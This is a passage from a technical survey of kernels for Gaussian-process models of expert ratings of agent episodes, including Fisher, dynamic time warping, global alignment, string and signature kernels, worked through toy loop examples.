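| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its foot up | 12 | Better than the ordinary kernel, by a smaller margin |
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | 4 | Better than every other model-free method |
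| Three-link arm reaching a target | 12 | Found an optimal policy almost immediately; model-free methods without a Gaussian process needed about 1,000 episodes |
| Bicycle balancing | 100 | No improvement in 300 episodes |

In cart-pole, two standard model-free methods needed at least 1,250 episodes to reach a similar level. Tuning does not explain these large gains, because the width of the ordinary kernel was tuned for each task while α stayed at 1.

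The gain was smaller in the Acrobot task because small parameter changes produced very different action sequences. This left more distinct behaviours to search, so treating similar ones as redundant helped less.

The bicycle had to stay upright for ten minutes of simulated time, and its rider could turn the handlebars or shift their weight. Wilson and colleagues explain the failure with two riders. One steers right, left, right, left, and the other left, right, left, right. Both bicycles move in much the same way, but the riders' steering patterns are opposite at every step. If each rider follows their own pattern with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the other's action, the kernel value after 100 steps is 3 × 10⁻¹², the same as for the mirror-image walkers. The kernel treats almost every policy as new, so the search can't narrow down. Later kernels avoid this problem by simulating both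 policies and comparing the resulting motion.

The ordinary kernel also failed on the bicycle, so 100 parameters may have been too many for either kernel. Another result in the same paper, however, suggests a problem with the behaviour-based kernel. Wilson and colleagues introduce a method that learns a simple simulator from the recorded episodes and uses its predicted return as the prior mean of the Gaussian process. A weight chosen by maximum likelihood reduces the simulator's influence when its predictions are poor. This method found a balancing policy within 300 episodes with a linear kernel on the policy parameters, even though the simulator was inaccurate, but made no progress with the behaviour-based kernel. The linear kernel had one advantage, because its own parameters were re-estimated after each policy.

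### An attempt to reproduce the results

In a bachelor's thesis at Darmstadt, *Trajectory Kernel for Bayesian Optimization*, Rinder (2018) could not reproduce these gains. In a cart-pole task with continuous actions, the behaviour-based kernel did far worse than two standard kernels on the parameters, averaged over ten trials. Rinder had to guess many settings that the 2014 paper did not report.

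One of these guesses could explain much of the failure. The policy chose an action between −1 and 1 by a linear rule and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. If two such policies differ by 0.1 in their intended action, a single step adds 0.1²/(2 × 0.001²) = 5,000 to the KL divergence, and an episode had up to 1,000 steps. Unless α is tiny, every kernel value between different policies is zero to machine precision. Rinder noticed the problem and tuned the length scale, a step he called mandatory for this kernel.

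The Gram matrix was sometimes not positive definite. Rinder doubled the noise variance until it was, so the model gave less weight to every measured return because of a defect in the kernel. Estimated distances could also be negative, since the log-ratio of a recorded episode can have either sign, and he set the negative ones to zero. The trajectory kernels took between 3 and 22 times as much computing time as the squared-exponential kernel.

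Rinder also proposed a kernel that compares the actions two policies would intend in each of up to 500 recorded states. For continuous actions, it uses the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of intended actions, so it is valid for every α. This distance doesn't grow with episode length, and the kernel can compare two policies that have never run. In the same cart-pole test, it found good policies faster than the standard kernels did. In other tests, which restricted the search to a local region, it did slightly better or somewhat worse. Ten trials of one student's implementation can't overturn the 2014 results, but they show how sensitive the method is to the amount of randomness in the policy.

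### Comparing single episodes with the Fisher kernel

A kernel on policies can't distinguish two runs of the same policy. To do that, a kernel has to take the recorded actions as input.

The Fisher kernel does this, and Ghavamzadeh and Engel used it for policy search in *Bayesian Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2006). The fullest account is Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2026), in *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a reposting of their 2016 journal article. They start from the score vector of an episode:

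u(τ) = ∇ log P(τ|θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ, θ).

It has one entry per policy parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the episode changes with that parameter. The transition probabilities drop out again, because they do not depend on θ. The Fisher information matrix is the average of u(τ)u(τ)ᵀ over the policy's own episodes,

G = E[u(τ)u(τ)ᵀ],

and the two kernels are

linear: k(τ, τ′) = u(τ)ᵀG⁻¹u(τ′)

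quadratic: k(τ, τ′) = (1 + u(τ)ᵀG⁻¹u(τ′))².

Both are valid. Multiplying by G⁻¹ also makes them independent of how the designer parameterises the policy.

Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be its probability of taking the left-loop step at any corner. A left-loop step adds 1 − p to the score, and a step in the other direction adds −p. Over four steps, G = 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the left loop has score 2, the right loop has score −2, and G = 1. Under the linear kernel, each loop has variance 4 and their covariance is −4. If the expert rates the left loop 9, with a prior mean of 5 and β = 1, the model predicts 8.2 for the left loop and 1.8 for the right one, which is close to the expert's rating of 2. If the expert liked loops in both directions, the model would make the same prediction for the right loop with the same confidence, and it would be quite wrong.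 The quadratic kernel gives the two loops a correlation of 9/25 = 0.36, so a high rating for one raises the prediction for the other.

If the policy can also wait with a fixed probability that does not depend on θ, waiting adds nothing to the score. The paused loop then has the same score as the left loop, as this rater would want. If a parameter controls the probability of waiting, the two scores differ.

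Because the score is a sum of step vectors, the linear kernel is one of the sum kernels from the previous section and ignores the order of the steps. The scores of a policy's own episodes average to zero, so with this kernel the model's average return for the policy always equals the prior mean. If the expert's ratings average 7 and the prior mean is 5, the linear kernel can't represent the difference. Adding a constant to the kernel fixes this.

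### What Ghavamzadeh and colleagues fitted

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues wanted to estimate the gradient of the expected return, which gives the direction in which to change the policy. They used the linear kernel for a Gaussian process on measured episode returns, and the quadratic kernel for Gaussian processes on the return multiplied by each entry of the score. Only the first model predicts a single number per episode, as a model of ratings must.

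Ghavamzadeh and colleagues chose these kernels because the integrals then have exact solutions. With the linear kernel, the integral of ∇P(τ|θ) k(τ, τᵢ) over all episodes is E[u(τ)u(τ)ᵀ]G⁻¹u(τᵢ), which equals u(τᵢ). The estimated gradient is therefore U(K + βI)⁻¹y, where the columns of U are the score vectors and y contains the returns. The usual Monte Carlo estimate is the average of each return times its score. They admit that choosing a kernel to make the integrals exact has a drawback that is hard to quantify.

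In their simplest test, an episode is a single number a drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the reward is a or a². With the reward a and ten samples, the estimated gradient for the mean of the policy had a standard deviation of 0.438 with Monte Carlo and 0.050 with the Gaussian process. With 100 samples, these fell to 0.140 and 0.000001. The Gaussian process does this well because the score vector is (a, a² − 1). Both rewards are linear functions of the score, apart from a constant, and the quadratic kernel can also represent their products with the score. The kernel therefore fits this problem exactly, but few real problems would allow such a fit.

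The second, more demanding test uses a linear system that runs for 20 steps, with a cost that depends on squared states and actions. When Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used the quadratic kernel to improve the policy, it beat Monte Carlo with 10, 20 and 40 episodes per update, but not with 5. With so few episodes the prior dominates, and this prior wasn't informative. Taking smaller steps when the gradient's posterior variance was large made the method better than Monte Carlo even with 5 episodes. Daniel and colleagues did not use the variance in this way.

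### Episodes from several policies

Both the score and G depend on the current parameters θ. After every update, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recompute G and record new episodes. They describe current policy gradient methods, including their own, as extremely wasteful because these methods have no disciplined way to use data from earlier policies. Wilson and colleagues see this as the main contrast between the two kernels, because theirs reuses old episodes to predict the returns of new policies.

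The loops show how much the Fisher kernel depends on the policy, even when the episodes and the rater stay the same. At p = 0.9, the score of the left loop is 0.4 and that of the right loop is −3.6, with G = 0.36. The prior variance falls from 4 to 0.44 for the left loop and rises from 4 to 36 for the right loop, while the covariance stays at −4. If the expert rates the left loop 9, the prediction for the right loop is −6.1, which is off the scale, with a standard deviation of about 5.

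A designer can compare rated episodes from several policies by using one fixed reference policy. Each episode's log must contain all states and actions, and the reference policy must be available to compute the gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ) at each step. G can come from episodes that the reference policy produced. The policies that produced the rated episodes aren't needed, so an episode steered by a person can be compared too, as long as its actions have the same format.

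Most systems would log only the probability that the acting policy gave to the action it took. The log-ratio in the behaviour-based kernel also requires the probability of that action under the other policy, so the designer has to store a copy of every policy. With 50 policies and one 1,000-step episode from each, filling in the Gram matrix takes 2.5 million action probabilities.

These stored policies can also give a valid kernel on episodes. An episode's features are its log-ratios under each stored policy relative to a reference policy. If the reference chooses each direction half the time and the stored policies are A and B, the left loop has the features 2.4 and −6.4, and the right loop has −6.4 and 2.4. A squared-exponential kernel on these features is valid for every length scale. Like the other kernels based on action probabilities, it would still separate the two cyclists.

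These kernels assume policies with some randomness. If two deterministic policies differ in a state that either one visits, their KL divergence is infinite and the kernel value is zero. *Augmented Bayesian Policy Search* (2024) is designed for deterministic policies and puts the information from the episodes into the prior mean instead of the kernel. The mean uses estimated action values, the returns expected after taking a given action in a given state, to predict how a small change in the policy affects its return. The method works well on simulated locomotion tasks, though only with linear policies.

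The linear Fisher kernel is also less informative for large policies. Under this kernel, the average prior variance of an episode equals the number of parameters n, whatever the episode's length, while the covariance between two independent runs is typically only about √n. Their correlation is therefore around 0.1 for a policy with 100 parameters and 0.03 for one with 1,000, so a rating of one run gives little information about another. *Deep Bayesian Quadrature Policy Optimization* (2020) likewise reports that a related method, with a Fisher kernel on single state–action pairs, does not scale to nonlinear policies with more than 1,000 parameters, and extends the method to larger ones.

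### Learning from every step

If the agent measures a reward at every step, it can use more information than one return per episode. Temporal-difference learning is based on the relation between the values of successive steps. Let Q(z) be the expected future return from the state–action pair z, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe, one can give Q a Gaussian-process prior and treat each reward as a noisy difference:

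r(zₜ) = Q(zₜ) − γQ(zₜ₊₁) + noise.

The difference is linear in Q, so the posterior stays Gaussian. An episode with T steps provides T observations instead of one. For episodes that end, the noise model in their article makes this equivalent to ordinary regression on the return from each step onwards.

*Policy Search via Bayesian Optimization with Temporal Difference Gaussian Processes*, which appeared in 2025 and has a 2026 conference version, brings this idea to Bayesian optimisation of policies. It addresses a problem that Wilson and colleagues also raised, that standard Bayesian optimisation discards the sequence of events behind each return. It applies a temporal-difference model to discounted returns over an infinite horizon, rather than changing how policies are compared by their action probabilities. It proves bounds on the model's error and on the regret of the search. In simulated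 control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, its method beat both a reinforcement learning baseline and a Bayesian optimisation method that ignores the sequence.

An expert who gives one rating per episode can't supply the step rewards that this method needs. With γ = 1, the rewards of a finished episode add up to Q(z₀) plus noise, because the later values cancel. A single rating is therefore one noisy observation of the value at the first step, so the temporal-difference model has no advantage over regression on whole-episode scores.

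## Similarity by matching two episodes step by step

Kernels based on action probabilities treat the two cyclists who alternate left and right in opposite order as unrelated, even though their rides match almost perfectly if one is shifted by a step. Dynamic time warping (DTW), which Sakoe and Chiba first proposed around 1970, aligns two sequences that may run at different speeds so that the total difference between matched steps is as small as possible.

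An alignment is a list of pairs (i, j), each matching step i of one episode with step j of the other. In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), the list starts with the pair of first steps and ends with the pair of last steps, and each new pair moves forward one step in either episode or both. An alignment therefore never skips a step or goes back, but it can match a step more than once. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its pairs, for example the squared distances ‖sᵢ − s′ⱼ‖² between states. The DTW cost of two episodes is the lowest cost of any alignment between them.

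There is no need to try every alignment. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of one episode with the first j steps of the other. The last pair must be (i, j), and there are only three possible pairs before it, so

C(i, j) = ‖sᵢ − s′ⱼ‖² + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}.

Filling in a table from the top left corner gives the answer in the bottom right corner. The rows are the steps of the left loop, and the columns are the steps of the right loop. Each cell gives the cost of the pair, followed by C(i, j) in brackets.

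| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(0,0)** | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (4) | 0 (4) |
| **(1,0)** | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) |
| **(1,1)** | 2 (3) | 1 (2) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) | 2 (4) |
| **(0,1)** | 1 (4) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) | 2 (4) | 1 (4) |
| **(0,0)** | 0 (4) | 1 (3) | 2 (4) | 1 (4) | 0 (4) |

The DTW cost is 4. The left and paused loops have a DTW cost of 0, because the alignment can match the left loop's single (1,1) with both copies in the paused loop. If each mismatched action adds 1, the total for the two cyclists is 2 however long they ride, because only the first and last pairs are mismatched.

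### Negative variances

The obvious kernel is exp(−αD), where D is the DTW cost. At α = 0.5, the left loop has a similarity of 1 with the paused loop and 0.14 with the right loop, which suits this rater. But the kernel isn't positive definite. DTW takes a minimum over alignments, and the best alignment of A with B may be unrelated to the best alignment of B with C.

An episode in which the agent stands at (0,0) for five steps has a cost of 4 with the left loop and 6 with the paused loop, since each step at (1,1) adds 2. The two loops have a similarity of 1, so under the model their consistent ratings are always equal, and they must have the same covariance with any third episode. But the kernel gives exp(−4α) for the left loop and exp(−6α) for the paused loop, which differ for every positive α. The kernel is therefore invalid for every positive α, while Schoenberg's condition shows only that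 it is invalid for some α.

Suppose α = 0.1, the prior mean is 5, the prior variance is 4, and the expert is very consistent, with β = 0.04. If the expert rates the left loop 9 and the paused loop 8.6, the model predicts 9.7 for the agent that stands still, with a variance of −0.43. If the two ratings were swapped, the prediction would be 4.9. Swapping the ratings changes the prediction this much because the formula for the mean divides each eigenvector's contribution by its eigenvalue plus β. The difference between the two loops has eigenvalue 0, so the formula divides the 0.4-point disagreement by only 0.04. This does no harm in a valid model, because a difference with zero variance also has zero covariance with every other episode.

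With β = 1, the noise at first keeps the variance for the standing agent from being negative, but after 22 ratings of each loop the variance is negative again. If the Gram matrix of the rated episodes has a negative eigenvalue larger in size than β, the marginal likelihood can also be undefined, and standard software stops with an error. It would not stop in this example, because the Gram matrix of the two rated loops is valid and the problem arises only when the third episode is added.

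*Predictive modelling of football injuries* (2016) used a DTW-based covariance in a Gaussian process on footballers' match and training records. It acknowledges that this covariance may not be valid, but argues that Gaussian-process regression still has a solution as long as the matrix is invertible. That is true, but the solution can contain a negative variance, as the loops show.

### Repairs and what they cost

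The most common repair adds a constant to the diagonal of the Gram matrix until no eigenvalue is negative. For a Gaussian process, this means treating the expert as less consistent than they are, as Rinder did with the behaviour-based kernel. The eigenvalue check also covers only the rated episodes, so it would miss the problem with the standing agent.

Another repair is to build the similarity matrix over both rated and unrated episodes, then set its negative eigenvalues to zero or flip their sign. The result is a valid covariance for those episodes only. When the robot produces a new episode, the designer has to repeat the repair, which changes the prior for the old episodes.

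A third option is to turn the costs into features. The designer picks a few reference episodes, computes each episode's DTW cost to every reference, and uses the vector of costs as the input to a squared-exponential kernel. With the left and right loops as references, the left and paused loops both have the features (0, 4) and the right loop has (4, 0). This kernel is valid at every length scale, but it can't distinguish two episodes that have the same cost to each reference.

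### Summing over every alignment

The global alignment kernel avoids the minimum. Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, add up the contributions of all alignments π:

k(τ, τ′) = Σ_π Π κ(sᵢ, s′ⱼ),

where the product runs over the pairs (i, j) in π, and the local kernel κ gives the similarity of two states. With κ = exp(−cost), each alignment contributes the exponential of minus its total cost, so cheap alignments dominate the sum. Two episodes are similar if many good alignments exist between them. The computation is the DTW table with a sum in place of the minimum and a product in place of the sum:

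M(i, j) = κ(sᵢ, s′ⱼ) [M(i−1, j) + M(i, j−1) + M(i−1, j−1)],

starting from M(0, 0) = 1, with zeros along the rest of the border. The last entry is the kernel value.

Cuturi and colleagues prove that the kernel is positive definite if χ = κ/(1 + κ) is. An episode can be stretched by repeating each of its states one or more times. Two stretched episodes of equal length are compared by multiplying the values of χ at each step, and two of different lengths get 0. This comparison is a positive definite kernel, and so is its sum over all ways of stretching both episodes. Removing the repeated pairs from two stretched episodes of equal length leaves an alignment. Each pair in the alignment can occur one or more times in the stretched episodes, so it contributes χ + χ² + χ³ + … = χ/(1 − χ), which is κ.

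The 2006 paper reports that the ordinary Gaussian kernel met this condition in practice, but Cuturi (2011), in *Fast Global Alignment Kernels*, found a set of points on which the kernel does not meet it. His fix starts from half a Gaussian kernel, χ = g/2, which gives κ = g/(2 − g). This κ still equals 1 for identical states. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) describes it as a common choice. Cuturi also shows that no proof could cover every positive definite κ, so some condition is unavoidable.

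For the loops, let g be 0.5 for neighbouring corners and 0.25 for opposite ones, so κ is 1/3 and 1/7 respectively. The sums are 10.3 for the left loop with itself, 40.7 for the paused loop with itself, 15.2 for the left loop with the paused one, and 0.66 for the left loop with the right one. Dividing by √(k(τ, τ) k(τ′, τ′)) gives the left loop a similarity of 0.74 with the paused loop and 0.06 with the right one. Unlike DTW, this kernel is therefore sensitive to the pause.

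### Long episodes and unequal lengths

In the 2006 experiments, an episode's kernel value with itself was many orders of magnitude larger than its value with any other episode, so the diagonal dominated the Gram matrix. With such a matrix, rating one episode barely changes a Gaussian process's predictions for the others. Cuturi and colleagues took the logarithm of the kernel and shifted the eigenvalues, which gave up the guarantee of positive definiteness they had proved.

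Cuturi's later analysis traces the dominance to unequal lengths. As κ becomes wider, all states look alike and the kernel counts alignments, whose number depends only on the two lengths. If all episodes have the same length, a wide enough κ removes the dominance. In his experiments, the candidate widths grow with the square root of the typical length. He also suggests raising κ to a small power, but his proof doesn't cover this. At small powers κ approaches an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which fails the condition.

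His rule of thumb for unequal lengths is that one series should be at most twice as long as the other. He based it on lengths of up to 50, and it is loose even there. If the agent never moves in either of two episodes, every pair of steps matches perfectly. Yet whatever the width of κ, the episodes' similarity is only 0.26 with 5 and 10 steps, 0.002 with 25 and 50 steps, and about 0.03 with 1,000 and 1,100 steps. A designer can resample all episodes to one length and, as with averaged visits, add a separate kernel on duration.

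Long episodes also take time to compare, because both DTW and the global alignment kernel fill in one cell for every pair of steps, as many as the terms in the double sums of a visitation kernel. People often speed up DTW by allowing only pairs with |i − j| below some limit T, known as the Sakoe–Chiba band. This cut-off isn't positive definite, so Cuturi replaces it with a weight that falls linearly to zero, ω(i, j) = max(0, 1 − |i − j|/T), and uses κ = ωg/(2 − ωg). With T = 100, two episodes of 1,000 steps need about a fifth of the cells, but the kernel is exactly zero for any two episodes whose lengths differ by T or more.

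Overflow is a smaller problem. If an agent stands still for 1,000 steps, its trajectory has a kernel value of about 10⁷⁶³ with itself. This is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs have to work with logarithms.

### What the experiments predicted

Cuturi and colleagues tested the kernel on recordings of nine spoken letters that sound alike, such as B, D and E. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that also uses kernels, to identify the letter from 1,433 recordings. It misclassified 5.4 per cent of another 2,291 recordings, compared with 11.5 per cent for an earlier kernel based on DTW and 11.7 per cent for a hidden Markov model, the conventional method. These results are for the rescaled and shifted version of the kernel, not the one in the theorem.

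The 2011 experiments used five datasets of 440 to 2,858 series, including vowels, handwriting, sign language and days of motorway traffic. The classifier again predicted classes, such as the day of the week. The global alignment kernel and its faster version performed about equally well, and both compared favourably with three kernels based on DTW. The DTW kernels often produced invalid matrices, and Cuturi advises against the plain exp(−αD) for most applications. *Emotional Expression Classification using Time-Series Kernels* (2013) applied both global alignment and DTW kernels to facial expressions, also to predict classes.

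Regression is closer to predicting ratings, and in a regression test on wheat harvests the global alignment kernel did worse than simpler kernels. Friedli, Steinert and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Modeling with Genotype × Environment Kernels for Wheat Performance Prediction*, fitted Gaussian processes to wheat yield and protein content from Swiss field trials between 1990 and 2023. One kernel compared the wheat varieties and another the weather in six periods of the growing season. For places and years with no earlier data, the median squared error for yield was about 151 with the global alignment kernel on the weather, 128 to 130 with a Gaussian kernel on ordinary distances, and 119 to 120 with an exponential one. Predicting the overall average gave 178. The order was the same for protein, and a single measurement from the new place and year narrowed the gaps.

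All the weather series had the same six periods, so the alignment had no differences in length or pace to correct for. Matching a dry April with a dry May may even have hurt, since wheat needs different weather at different stages. Robot episodes with a fixed timetable could have the same problem.

### Action sequences as strings

If actions are discrete, an episode's actions form a string of symbols. *Text Classification using String Kernels* (Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues, 2002) represents a text by all its subsequences of k characters, which keep their order but may have gaps. Each occurrence of a subsequence adds λ^l to that subsequence's feature, where l is the length of the stretch it spans and λ lies between 0 and 1, so longer gaps make it count less. The kernel is the inner product of two texts' features, so it is valid. *Recurrent Kernel Networks* (2019) uses a variant that penalises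 only the gaps, which for a fixed k changes the kernel by a constant factor.

The left loop's moves are east, north, west and south, written ENWS, and the right loop's are NESW. With k = 2, the left loop has the features EN, NW and WS with weight λ², EW and NS with weight λ³, and ES with weight λ⁴. The two loops share EW, NS, ES and NW, which each contribute λ⁶, so the kernel value is 4λ⁶. The paused loop's string is ENHWS, where H stands for holding still, and it contains all six of the left loop's pairs.

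The table compares the three kernels after the expert gives the left loop a rating of 9, with prior variance 4 and β = 1. It uses α = 0.5 for DTW and λ = 0.5 for the string kernel, and all similarities are normalised.

| Kernel | Paused loop: similarity, prediction (variance) | Right loop: similarity, prediction (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−αD) with DTW | 1, 8.2 (0.8) | 0.14, 5.4 (3.9) |
| Global alignment | 0.74, 7.4 (2.2) | 0.06, 5.2 (4.0) |
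| String, pairs of moves | 0.67, 7.1 (2.6) | 0.28, 5.9 (3.7) |

All three rank the loops as the rater would. The string kernel assigns the right loop some similarity because that loop also goes east before it goes west. The kernel also treats all different actions as equally dissimilar, so a slight left turn and a sharp left turn are as different as left and right. It compares only the moves, so it can't distinguish the same walk in two different rooms.

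### Alignment on robot trajectories

No published work seems to fit a Gaussian process with an alignment kernel to human ratings of robot or agent episodes. Robotics researchers often use DTW, but for other purposes. *Task-Adaptive Robot Learning from Demonstration with Gaussian Process Models under Replication* (2020) aligns demonstrations in time before fitting Gaussian processes that take time as input. *BATCH* (2026) uses DTW to find the parts of human recordings that best match a stretch of robot movement, then trains the robot's policy on the matched pairs.

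*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) comes closest to testing what DTW can distinguish. It classifies movement cycles by their DTW similarity to reference movements, within a band of 20 steps. At the chosen threshold, the classifier accepted every recorded cycle and correctly rejected 85.7 per cent of the control trajectories. Nearly all the controls it wrongly accepted were time-reversed movements.

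The left and right loops are also reversals of each other. The DTW cost between them is 4, but only because they are on opposite sides of the square at two of the five steps. The cost is low when a reversed movement stays close to the original, and zero when the movement goes out and back along the same line. A rater may see a large difference between pulling a drawer open smoothly and yanking it open before easing it shut. Adding velocity to each state would help, because a reversed movement passes through the same places with the opposite velocity.

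## Signature kernels

The signature of a path turns an episode of any length into a list of numbers that records how the path's coordinates moved and in what order. An alignment kernel, by contrast, compares the places that two episodes pass through, so it can give a movement and its reversal a high similarity. The inner product of two signatures is always a valid kernel, without the extra condition that the global alignment kernel needs.

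### Displacement, then area

Join an episode's recorded states with straight lines, so that the episode becomes a path x(t) with coordinates x₁(t), …, x_d(t). The signature describes this path level by level. Level zero is always the number 1. Level one is the total displacement, Sⁱ = xᵢ(T) − xᵢ(0), where T is the final time. Level two has one number for every ordered pair of coordinates:

Sⁱʲ = ∫∫ dxᵢ(s) dxⱼ(t), over all times s < t.

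Entry (i, j) of the signature's second level adds up the products of each small movement in coordinate i with every later small movement in coordinate j. Level three does the same for three movements in order, and so on, so level m has d^m numbers for a trajectory with d coordinates.

On the square, coordinate 1 runs east and coordinate 2 runs north. The left loop moves east, north, west and south. S¹² is the sum of the products of each move east or west with every later move north or south. East then north gives 1, east then south gives −1, and west then south gives 1, which sum to 1. S²¹ reverses the order, so its only pair is north then west, which gives −1. The right loop has the opposite values, −1 and 1. Both loops end where they began, so all their other terms at levels one and two are zero.

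S¹² + S²¹ always equals S¹S², so the sum adds no information beyond level one, and the new information is in the difference. Half the difference, ½(S¹² − S²¹), is the signed area that the path encloses once a straight line joins its end to its start. It is positive for anticlockwise paths, and equals 1 for the left loop and −1 for the right. The signed area separates these loops as well as the earlier repair, which counted left turns minus right turns, and the signature kernel includes it without anyone having to design a feature by hand.

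### The loops at level two

A signature kernel adds up the inner products of two episodes' signatures, level by level, with a weight for each level:

k(τ, τ′) = Σₘ σₘ² ⟨Sₘ(τ), Sₘ(τ′)⟩.

With unit weights and levels zero to two, the kernel value k between the left loop and itself is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and between the left and right loops it is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Holding still adds no movement, so the paused loop has the same signature as the left loop, and the kernel value between them is also 3.

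After normalisation, the left and right loops have a similarity of −1/3. If the expert rates the left loop +1 with noise variance 0.25, the model predicts −0.33/1.25 = −0.27 for the right loop, with variance 0.91. For the paused loop it predicts 0.8, with variance 0.2. A kernel on corner visits predicted 0.8 for the right loop as well. On the ten-point scale, with the prior from the earlier examples, a rating of 9 for the left loop gives predictions of 3.9 for the right loop and 8.2 for the paused one.

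Left and right loops have no displacement, so at level two the model's rating for them is a constant plus a multiple of the signed area. As with the linear Fisher kernel, the model therefore predicts that a rater who likes left loops probably dislikes right ones. Modeling a rater who likes loops in either direction and dislikes standing still requires the square of the signed area, which level two does not contain.

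### What a signature determines

Level four does contain that square. The product of any two signature terms is a sum of terms at higher levels; for example, S¹S² = S¹² + S²¹. Linear functions of the signature are therefore closed under multiplication, like polynomials. For any two paths with different signatures, some linear function takes different values on them. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, these two properties let linear functions of the signature approximate any continuous function of paths as closely as one likes on any compact set of paths. Toth and Oberhauser call this universality. The theorem doesn't give the number of levels needed to model a given rater's taste.

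Universality applies only to differences between paths that change the signature. Toth and Oberhauser quote the result that two paths have the same signature if and only if following one forwards and then the other backwards gives a path that completely retraces itself. Paths that differ only in speed meet this condition, which is why the paused loop matches the left one. So do paths that differ only by a detour that returns along the same line.

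Toth and Oberhauser consider retracing negligible in practice and suggest thinking of the signature as ignoring only speed. This may be fair for speech or handwriting, but robots often retrace their paths. A robot that opens a drawer and closes it along the same line has the same signature as a robot that never moved. The right loop is the left loop in reverse, so an agent that walks left then right and an agent that walks right then left both have the same signature as an agent that stood still. A signature kernel on positions alone predicts the same rating for all three agents, whatever level it truncates the signature at.

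The signature also depends only on movements, so the same loop in a different room has the same signature. Toth and Oberhauser avoid this by defining every path to start at the origin, which adds a movement from the origin to the episode's first state.

### Adding a clock

If pace matters to the rater, the designer can add time as a coordinate. Toth and Oberhauser do this by replacing x(t) with the path (wt, x(t)), where w ≥ 0 is a free parameter (they call it τ, which denotes an episode here). At w = 0 the kernel does not depend on speed, and a larger w lets ratings vary more with speed under the prior. For w > 0 the time coordinate always increases, so the path never retraces itself and the full signature determines the episode.

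At level one, the clock's displacement is 4w for the left loop and 5w for the paused loop. At level two, the term that accumulates the agent's east coordinate over time is 2w for the left loop and 3w for the paused loop, because the agent spends an extra step on the eastern side in the paused loop. The same holds for the north coordinate.

These differences make the left and paused loops separate inputs, but the normalised kernel hardly reflects them. The table gives each loop's similarity to the left loop, computed from signature levels zero to two. The last two columns use a different kernel, exp(−¼‖S(τ) − S(τ′)‖²), which depends on the distance between two signatures.

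| w | Paused loop, normalised | Right loop, normalised | Paused loop, distance | Right loop, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

In the normalised kernel, a faster clock mostly makes the right loop more similar to the left one. The two loops take equally long and spend equal time on each side of the square, so all their clock terms agree, and as w grows these terms outweigh the area. Multiplying the positions by 3 helps, giving the right loop a similarity of −0.57 and the paused loop 0.98 at w = 0.5. In the distance kernel, terms that two episodes share cancel out, so the clock affects only the paused loop. This kernel is valid by Schoenberg's theorem, but the predicted rating is no longer a linear function of the signature.

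Adding a time coordinate alone doesn't distinguish the left-then-right and right-then-left double walks at level two, because both last eight steps, spend equal time on each side and enclose no net area. They differ at level three, where the running signed area summed over time is 4w for the walk that starts with the left loop and −4w for the other.

### A Gaussian process on signatures

The Gaussian process of Toth and Oberhauser uses this kernel with independent Gaussian weights on the signature terms. It never has to list those terms, because each level's inner product is a sum over steps. Let Δxᵢ and Δyⱼ be the i-th movement of one episode and the j-th movement of the other. The level-two term is

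Σ_{i≤i′} Σ_{j≤j′} c ⟨Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ⟩⟨Δxᵢ′, Δyⱼ′⟩,

where c is 1 if all the steps differ, ½ if one of the episodes contributes the same step twice, and ¼ if both do. Level m uses m steps from each episode in order. A running sum over a table of step pairs gives each level from the one before, so the work for one pair of episodes grows with the product of their lengths.

To simplify the algorithms, Toth and Oberhauser leave out all products that use the same step twice. They describe this as a good approximation that becomes exact as the sampling gets finer, but it fails for coarse paths. For the loops, whose steps are long, the approximation gives k = 5 between the left loop and itself and k = 1 between the left and right loops. The similarity is then 0.2 instead of −0.33, which changes the sign of the right loop's predicted rating. With every step split into ten, the similarity is −0.32.

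Unlike a kernel that sums over visited states, the signature kernel converges as the time between recorded states shrinks, so recording a robot at 100 Hz instead of 10 Hz hardly changes it.

#### Lifting the states

Straight-line inner products treat a metre to the east the same way everywhere. A static kernel κ on single states, such as a Gaussian, removes this restriction. Király and Oberhauser introduced the idea in 2019. The path now runs through the feature space of κ, and the inner product of two movements becomes

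κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ₊₁) − κ(xᵢ, yⱼ₊₁) − κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ) + κ(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The formula needs only four kernel values, even if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Suppose κ is 0.5 between neighbouring corners and 0.25 between opposite ones. The move east along the southern side and the move west along the northern side then have an inner product of −0.5 instead of −1, so they no longer cancel. With this lift, the loop and its copy in a distant room have almost no similarity beyond the constant from level zero. A path that retraces itself exactly also retraces itself in the feature space, so the lift doesn't help with the drawer.

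The full model also adds delayed copies of each coordinate. It learns the delays, a length scale for each coordinate and a weight for each level from the data. It normalises each level separately before adding them. For the loops without a clock, this would give +1 at level zero and −1 at level two, so the model would predict the prior mean for the right loop. Level one would be zero divided by zero for any path that ends where it started, so code without a clock coordinate has to handle such paths as a special case.

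#### Accuracy and calibration

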